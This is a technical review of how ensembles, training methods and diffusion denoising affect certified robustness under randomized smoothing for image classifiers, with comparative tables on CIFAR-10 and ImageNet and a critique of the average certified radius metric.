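Certifying with ten networks takes ten times as long as with one. On real test sets, ten networks raise the average certified radius (ACR) by 1% to 21%, far less than the 191% modelled for a single input. Horváth and colleagues made the most extensive measurements, certifying 500 images each from the CIFAR-10 test set (every 20th image) and the ImageNet validation set (every 100th), with n = 100,000 and α = 0.001. Most of their ensembles average the logits of networks that differ only in their random seeds. For CIFAR-10, the single network in each comparison is the one that scored best on 500 other images.

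### Gains on CIFAR-10

The table shows ACR for one ResNet110 and for ten.

| Training | σ | One network | Ten networks | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.25 | 0.450 | 0.541 | 20% |
| Gaussian | 0.5 | 0.535 | 0.648 | 21% |
| Gaussian | 1.0 | 0.532 | 0.607 | 14% |
| Consistency | 0.25 | 0.546 | 0.583 | 7% |
| Consistency | 0.5 | 0.708 | 0.756 | 7% |
| Consistency | 1.0 | 0.778 | 0.809 | 4% |
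| SmoothAdv | 0.25 | 0.527 | 0.560 | 6% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.5 | 0.707 | 0.730 | 3% |
| SmoothAdv | 1.0 | 0.844 | 0.855 | 1% |

Three of these nine gains are below the 5% to 21% range in the paper's abstract, and all three come from the stronger training methods at the higher noise levels. This is probably because these methods already make a network's votes more consistent, which leaves less variance for averaging to remove.

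The certified accuracies at σ = 0.5 show where the gains occur.

| Training | Members | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1 | 65.8% | 42.2% | 22.0% | 10.8% |
| Gaussian | 10 | 69.0% | 49.8% | 29.8% | 15.0% |
| Consistency | 1 | 63.2% | 48.8% | 36.0% | 22.4% |
| Consistency | 10 | 65.0% | 49.4% | 38.6% | 26.2% |
| SmoothAdv | 1 | 52.6% | 46.0% | 37.2% | 28.0% |
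| SmoothAdv | 10 | 52.4% | 45.8% | 38.8% | 30.4% |

Horváth and colleagues also mention gains of up to 45% in certified accuracy. The 45% is a relative gain, from 6.6% to 9.6%, or 15 more images, with Gaussian training at a radius of 1.75. With SmoothAdv at σ = 1.0, the certified accuracy of one network and of ten differs by at most four images at any radius.

### ImageNet and other kinds of perturbation

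The ImageNet ensembles have only three members, all ResNet50 networks. The table again shows ACR.

| Training | σ | Best member | Two members | Three members | Gain from three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.25 | 0.516 | 0.538 | 0.545 | 6% |
| Consistency | 0.5 | 0.806 | 0.851 | 0.868 | 8% |
| Consistency | 1.0 | 1.022 | 1.086 | 1.108 | 8% |
| Gaussian | 1.0 | 0.856 | 0.944 | 0.968 | 13% |

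The paper's main table gives a smaller gain for Gaussian training (11%) because it compares the ensemble with a network that scored 0.875, better than any of its three members.

In each row, two networks give between 73% and 79% of the gain that three give over one. The variance formula predicts about three quarters, since two networks achieve half of the largest possible reduction in variance and three achieve two thirds.

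The gains grow with the noise level on ImageNet but are smallest at σ = 1.0 on CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern on ImageNet with their weighted ensemble of three ResNets of different depths, which gained 4% at σ = 0.25, 8% at σ = 0.5 and 10% at σ = 1.0. Image size may explain the difference between the datasets. Noise of σ = 1.0 destroys most of the detail in a small CIFAR-10 image, and averaging cannot recover it, while a larger ImageNet image remains partly recognizable.

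Plain ensembles also help against other kinds of perturbation, which call for other noise distributions and other radius formulas. Horváth and colleagues measured the following gains in ACR:

- When the attacker may change a limited number of pixels by any amount, three networks raised the ACR on ImageNet from 2.34 pixels to 2.99, or by 28%.
- Against the same attack on MNIST, three networks raised it from 3.23 pixels to 3.58 and ten raised it to 3.61. This test used all 10,000 test images.
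- When the sum of the absolute pixel changes is limited, three ResNet20 networks on CIFAR-10 raised the ACR from 0.571 to 0.610 and ten raised it to 0.622.

### How many members are worth having

Horváth and colleagues built ensembles of up to 50 ResNet20 networks on CIFAR-10. The table shows the share of the 50-member ensemble's ACR gain that smaller ensembles achieve, alongside the share of the variance reduction that the formula predicts.

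| Members | Formula | Gaussian, σ = 0.25 | Gaussian, σ = 1.0 | Consistency, σ = 0.25 | Consistency, σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 63% | 69% | 70% | 65% |
| 5 | 82% | 80% | 88% | 83% | 71% |
| 10 | 92% | 92% | 92% | 83% | 87% |
| 50 (gain in ACR) | – | 0.083 | 0.059 | 0.023 | 0.031 |

The formula fits well, given that the Consistency gains are small enough for chance differences of 0.002 to change the shares by several percentage points. Certifying the 500 images takes 4.1 hours with five ResNet20 networks and 41 hours with 50. With Gaussian training at σ = 0.25, going from five networks to 50 raises ACR from 0.500 to 0.517.

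### How much of the gain could be chance

Both the random seeds and the choice of test images affect the results. To measure the effect of the seeds, Horváth and colleagues certified 50 ResNet20 networks at σ = 0.25, individually and then as ten ensembles of five. The table gives means and standard deviations.

| Training | Members | ACR | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1 | 0.435 ± 0.005 | 61.1% ± 1.1 | 27.6% ± 0.9 |
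| Gaussian | 5 | 0.499 ± 0.003 | 66.6% ± 0.6 | 36.4% ± 0.4 |
| Consistency | 1 | 0.520 ± 0.005 | 63.6% ± 0.9 | 44.3% ± 0.9 |
| Consistency | 5 | 0.545 ± 0.002 | 64.9% ± 0.7 | 47.9% ± 0.7 |

With Gaussian training, ensembling raises ACR by 14 times the standard deviation between single networks, and with Consistency training by 5 times, so a lucky seed cannot explain either gain. At a radius of 0.25, however, the Consistency ensembles gain only 1.3 points of certified accuracy, about 1.5 standard deviations.

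Choosing the best of several networks takes much less computation than using an ensemble, because only one network then has to process the noisy copies. With Consistency training, the network that did best on the held-out images had an ACR of 0.528, about a third of the way from the average network to the average ensemble of five. With Gaussian training, the chosen network did no better than average, with an ACR of 0.434 against 0.435.

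All these networks were tested on the same 500 images, so the standard deviations don't include the error from using so few images. For a certified accuracy near 50%, that standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/500), or 2.2 percentage points. For ACR, it depends on how much the radii vary between images. The published accuracies for one Consistency network at σ = 0.5 imply that its radii have a standard deviation of about 0.73, so its ACR of 0.708 has a standard error of about 0.033, only slightly smaller than the ensemble's gain of 0.048.

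Testing both classifiers on the same images makes the comparison more precise than this suggests, because an image that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. The comparison depends only on the images that exactly one of them certifies. If the ensemble alone certifies b images and the single network alone certifies c, the difference in certified accuracy is (b − c)/500, with a standard error of about √(b + c)/500.

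With Gaussian training at σ = 0.5, an ensemble of ten networks certifies 38 more images at a radius of 0.75 than a single network does. The paper does not report how many images only the ensemble certifies or how many only the single network certifies, but even if these counts were 48 and 10, the standard error would be 1.5 percentage points, well below the difference of 7.6. With Consistency training at a radius of 0.5, the ensemble certifies only three more images. If the counts were 13 and 10, the standard error would be about 1 point, which is larger than the difference of 0.6. A difference of a point or less at a single radius is therefore not evidence that an ensemble helps.

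### The same number of network evaluations

Ten networks use a million evaluations for each image, and one network could use the same number to process a million noisy copies. Horváth and colleagues tested both options on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5. The table shows the results for Consistency training.

| | One network, 100,000 copies | One network, 1,000,000 copies | Ten networks, 100,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
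| ACR | 0.708 | 0.752 | 0.756 |
| Radius 0 | 63.2% | 63.2% | 65.0% |
| Radius 0.25 | 54.8% | 54.8% | 59.0% |
| Radius 0.5 | 48.8% | 48.8% | 49.4% |
| Radius 1.0 | 36.0% | 36.4% | 38.6% |
| Radius 1.5 | 22.4% | 23.0% | 26.2% |
| Radius 1.75 | 16.4% | 17.8% | 19.8% |
| Radius 2.0 | 0.0% | 14.6% | 0.0% |

The two ways of using the computation give practically equal ACR, but the ensemble certifies more images at every radius up to 1.75. The single network's ACR rises because using a million copies raises the largest certifiable radius from 1.91 to 2.17. Judging by the certified accuracies, about four fifths of the increase comes from radii above 1.91, on images where the votes were already almost unanimous.

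A million copies are a poor use of computation even for someone who needs a radius of 2.0. One Consistency network trained and certified at σ = 1.0 certifies 17.4% of the images at that radius with the usual 100,000 copies, though its accuracy at radius zero is lower, at 45.4%.

With Gaussian training, the ensemble does better by either measure. A million copies raise the single network's ACR from 0.535 to 0.552, while ten networks reach 0.648. On ImageNet at σ = 1.0, tripling the copies from 100,000 to 300,000 raises one Consistency network's ACR from 1.022 to 1.060, while three networks reach 1.108. With 300,000 copies, the single network also certifies 11.4% of the images at a radius of 4.0, a radius that can't be certified with 100,000.

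### The same number of parameters

One large network could also replace several small ones. A ResNet110 has 1.73 million parameters. Five ResNet20 networks together have 79% as many and take the same time to certify an image. The table compares the ACR of the two options on CIFAR-10.

| Training | σ | One ResNet20 | Five ResNet20 | One ResNet110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.25 | 0.434 | 0.500 | 0.450 |
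| Gaussian | 0.5 | 0.534 | 0.615 | 0.535 |
| Gaussian | 1.0 | 0.538 | 0.590 | 0.532 |
| Consistency | 0.25 | 0.528 | 0.547 | 0.546 |
| Consistency | 0.5 | 0.691 | 0.723 | 0.708 |
| Consistency | 1.0 | 0.757 | 0.779 | 0.778 |

With Gaussian training, the five small networks are far ahead, mainly because one ResNet110 is hardly better than one ResNet20, and at σ = 1.0 it is slightly worse. With Consistency training, the five small networks are clearly ahead only at σ = 0.5. At σ = 0.25, the ACRs are tied, but the five small networks certify more images at a radius of 0.75 (47.6% against 46.4%) and classify fewer correctly at radius zero (73.0% against 75.6%).

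In these results, several shallow networks are at least as good as one very deep one. The comparison doesn't include a single network made larger by adding width instead of depth, so it doesn't establish that an ensemble is the best use of a given number of parameters.

### The same training time

Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-20, a ResNet-26 and a ResNet-32 with MACER at σ = 0.5 on one NVIDIA GTX 1080 Ti graphics card. This took 8.8, 11.3 and 13.8 hours, or 33.9 hours in total, and fitting the ensemble weights took another minute and a half. A single ResNet-110 took 49.4 hours and had an ACR of 0.726, against 0.727 for the ensemble. Training the three smaller networks in parallel on three cards would take about 14 hours.

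However, 0.726 is the figure Zhai and colleagues published for MACER, and other measurements are lower. Liu and colleagues also built a six-member MACER ensemble that included a ResNet-110, and none of its members exceeded 0.701. Horváth and colleagues certified a ResNet-110 from Zhai and colleagues and obtained 0.668. The three small networks may therefore have done better than the near-tie suggests.

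The two models also differ in certified accuracy, despite their nearly equal ACRs. The published ResNet-110 has the higher certified accuracy at every radius up to 1.0, for example 66% compared with 64.7% at radius zero. The ensemble does better from 1.25 onwards and certifies 22.8% of the images at a radius of 1.5, compared with 19% for the ResNet-110.

Training time matters more when choosing between training methods. The next table combines the training and certification times that Horváth and colleagues report for CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5. Ensemble training times are multiples of the time for one network, and certification times are for 500 images.

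| Base classifier | Training | Certification | ACR | Radius 0 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet110, Gaussian | 1.7 h | 4.1 h | 0.535 | 65.8% | 22.0% |
| Ten ResNet110, Gaussian | 17 h | 41 h | 0.648 | 69.0% | 29.8% |
| One ResNet110, Consistency | 3.3 h | 4.1 h | 0.708 | 63.2% | 36.0% |
| Five ResNet20, Consistency | 3.9 h | 4.1 h | 0.723 | 62.2% | 36.4% |
| Ten ResNet110, Consistency | 33 h | 41 h | 0.756 | 65.0% | 38.6% |
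| One ResNet110, SmoothAdv | 28 h | 4.1 h | 0.707 | 52.6% | 37.2% |
| Ten ResNet110, SmoothAdv | 275 h | 41 h | 0.730 | 52.4% | 38.8% |

Switching from Gaussian to Consistency training doubles the training time without increasing certification time, and it raises ACR more than adding nine Gaussian networks does. However, the Gaussian ensemble is better at radii up to 0.5. Ten Consistency networks take only slightly longer to train than one SmoothAdv network and are better at radius zero and at 1.0, but each certificate requires ten times as much computation. Staged sampling considerably reduces certification time for both single networks and ensembles.

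### How ACR distorts the comparison

The equal-evaluation test illustrates Sun and colleagues' warning that ACR favors easy images and depends on the number of noisy copies, which can also put ensembles at a disadvantage. If the ten Consistency networks used only 10,000 copies, they would need 100,000 evaluations, the same as one network in an ordinary certification, and their largest radius would fall to 1.60. Their ACR, estimated from the published accuracies and the formula for sampling error, would be about 0.69. This is below the single network's 0.708, although the ensemble would still certify more images at nearly every radius up to 1.5.

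Sun and colleagues reviewed 13 papers on randomized smoothing from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Seven, including the one by Horváth and colleagues, used average certified radius and claimed the best results to date, although they did not improve certified accuracy at every radius. Mark Niklas Müller and Martin Vechev co-wrote both the Horváth paper and Sun and colleagues' critique.

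To show how easily a method can exploit ACR, Sun and colleagues changed Gaussian training. They dropped the hard images partway through, showed the network easy images more often, and searched for noise that fooled the network on images it usually got right. At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, these changes raised ACR from 0.562 to 0.760, higher than that of any of the six established methods they tested, but lowered accuracy at radius zero from 68.7% to 59.3%.

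They recommend two alternatives. When the sample count and failure probability are fixed, they recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius over all noise levels. When those settings vary, they recommend reporting the distribution of p_A, estimated from a large number of copies. One classifier is then clearly better than another if, for every threshold between 0.5 and 1, a larger share of its inputs has a p_A above that threshold.

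Plain ensembles come closer to meeting this standard than the specialized training methods do. At a fixed noise level and sample count, each radius corresponds to one threshold for p_A, so the certified accuracies can test this. At σ = 0.5, ensembles of ten Gaussian or ten Consistency networks have higher certified accuracy than the corresponding single network at all eight radii that Horváth and colleagues report. Ten SmoothAdv networks do slightly worse than one at radii of 0 and 0.5. The criticism of ACR therefore weakens the headline percentages, but most of the evidence that averaging helps still holds.

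### One better-trained network instead of ten

Newer training methods have caught up with the ensembles of 2021. In 2023, Jeong and colleagues introduced CAT-RS, which treats images differently depending on how confidently the network classifies them under noise. The table compares a single CAT-RS network, as measured by Sun and colleagues, with the ten Consistency networks of Horváth and colleagues on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5.

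| | ACR | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One CAT-RS network | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Ten Consistency networks | 0.756 | 65.0% | 49.4% | 38.6% | 26.2% |

The single CAT-RS network roughly matches the ensemble with a tenth of the network evaluations, apart from a small loss of accuracy at radius zero. Its ACR is lower at σ = 0.25 (0.562 against 0.583) and slightly higher at σ = 1.0 (0.815 against 0.809). Averaging several CAT-RS networks would probably help, but the table of gains on CIFAR-10 suggests an improvement of only a few percent.

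### Diffusion denoising

A larger change came from outside the work on training for noise, when Carlini and colleagues introduced one-step diffusion denoising in 2022. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) certified a pretrained classifier behind such a denoiser on CIFAR-10 without further training, using 10,000 noisy copies. With the best noise level for each radius, the classifier was 86.6% accurate at radius zero, slightly better than the 83.4% of ten Gaussian networks. It had lower certified accuracy than the best ensemble of Horváth and colleagues at a radius of 0.5 (57.0% compared with 60.4%) and at 1.0 (28.6% compared with 38.8%).

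The weakness at large radii comes from errors in the denoising. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, write the denoised image as

denoised image = x + σ · (ε − ε̂)

where ε is the noise in units of σ and ε̂ is the diffusion model's estimate of it. The remaining error grows with the noise level and produces images unlike those the classifier was trained on. Carlini and colleagues reduced the problem by fine-tuning the classifier on randomly noised and denoised images. Hedayatnia and colleagues look for the worst cases instead. They draw random noise for a training image, change the noise in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss after denoising, and train the classifier on the result.

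The table compares fine-tuning with the best ensemble from Horváth and colleagues at each radius. The fine-tuning experiment used 500 CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet-110 classifier.

| | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser and classifier, no fine-tuning | 61.4% | 45.2% | 30.6% | 23.0% |
| Fine-tuning on random noise | 69.6% | 57.0% | 48.8% | 42.8% |
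| Fine-tuning on worst-case noise | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% |
| Best ensemble of ten | 70.6% | 60.4% | 52.4% | 38.8% |

Fine-tuning a single classifier doubles certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0, while using ten networks adds at most eight points there to any of the standard training methods. However, the "single" classifier also requires a lot of computation. Its diffusion model for CIFAR-10 has 50 million parameters, about three times as many as ten ResNet110 networks. Sun, Mao and Vechev, who used a larger classifier than ResNet110, needed 14 seconds per image to process 10,000 noisy copies on an RTX 4090. Ten ResNet110 networks need about 30 seconds for the same number of copies on the much older RTX 2080 Ti, so the two approaches probably require computation of the same order per copy.

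### Choosing the noise level for each input

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* uses a second network differently. A small radius calls for little noise and a large radius for much, so no single noise level is best for every image. The second network looks at the image and chooses σ from a short list, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. The certificate remains valid as long as this choice is the same everywhere within the certified radius. To guarantee that, Sun, Mao and Vechev smooth the second network as well and proceed in three steps:

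1. Certify the chosen noise level with CERTIFY at a failure probability of α/2, which gives a radius R₁ within which the choice cannot change.
2. Certify the class at the chosen noise level, again at α/2, which gives a radius R₂.
3. Return the class with the smaller of the two radii.

The second network can also choose between classifiers, each with its own noise level. This choice has its own certificate, which avoids the flaw Mangal and colleagues found in cascades, where an attacker can change which member makes the prediction.

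The method adds 60% to the certification time, far less than nine extra networks would. On CIFAR-10, after fine-tuning, it reaches 70.5% at radius zero, 45.3% at 0.5, 17.8% at 1.25 and 6.7% at 2.0. The ten Consistency networks at σ = 0.5 are less accurate at radius zero (65.0%) but certify 49.4% at 0.5 and 32.0% at 1.25, using ten times as many noisy copies. Adapting the noise level therefore widens the range of radii that one classifier covers, but it is not a substitute for a base classifier that votes consistently.

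### The strongest recent results

The table below shows the best certified accuracy at each radius over all noise levels tested. On ImageNet, a fine-tuned diffusion-based classifier has higher certified accuracy than the plain ensembles at every radius in the table, while one without fine-tuning does so only at 0.5 and 1.0.

| | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
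| Three ResNet50 (Horváth and colleagues) | 57.0% | 44.6% | 38.4% | 28.6% | 21.2% |
| One-step denoising, no fine-tuning (Sun, Mao and Vechev) | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 24.0% | – |
| Worst-case fine-tuning (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues claim the best results to date at these radii on ImageNet, and on CIFAR-10 at radii of 0.75 and 1.0. They certified only 100 ImageNet images, so each of their ImageNet figures has a standard error of up to five percentage points. Their 19-point lead over the ensemble at a radius of 1.0 is far too large to be chance, but their 8-point lead at 3.0 could be chance. Size also explains part of the lead, because the diffusion model and the classifier together have 639 million parameters, about eight times as many as three ResNet50 networks.

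No ensemble of separately trained networks comes close to the fine-tuned classifier's ImageNet results at radii up to 1.5. The three-member ensembles that Yang and colleagues trained for diversity certify 38.8% at a radius of 1.5, about the same as plain averaging. On CIFAR-10, the gap is smaller at small radii. At 0.5, a weighted ensemble of six MACER networks from Liu and colleagues certifies 61.3%, within the margin of error of Hedayatnia and colleagues' 62.8%. At 1.0, the best ensemble, from Yang and colleagues, certifies 39.5%, compared with Hedayatnia and colleagues' 46.6%. CEAR, an ensemble method from 2026, certifies no more than 24% at that radius with σ = 0.5.

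DensePure, one of the leading methods, still uses a form of averaging, though. It takes a vote over 40 denoising runs for each noisy copy and certifies 42.2% of 500 ImageNet images at a radius of 2.0, about level with the 40% of Hedayatnia and colleagues. Denoising each copy once and averaging several fine-tuned classifiers would take less computation. In the ImageNet system of Hedayatnia and colleagues, the diffusion model accounts for 552 million of the 639 million parameters, so two more classifiers would add only 27% to the parameter count. However, all the classifiers would receive the same denoising errors, which would keep the correlation between them high and limit the gain.
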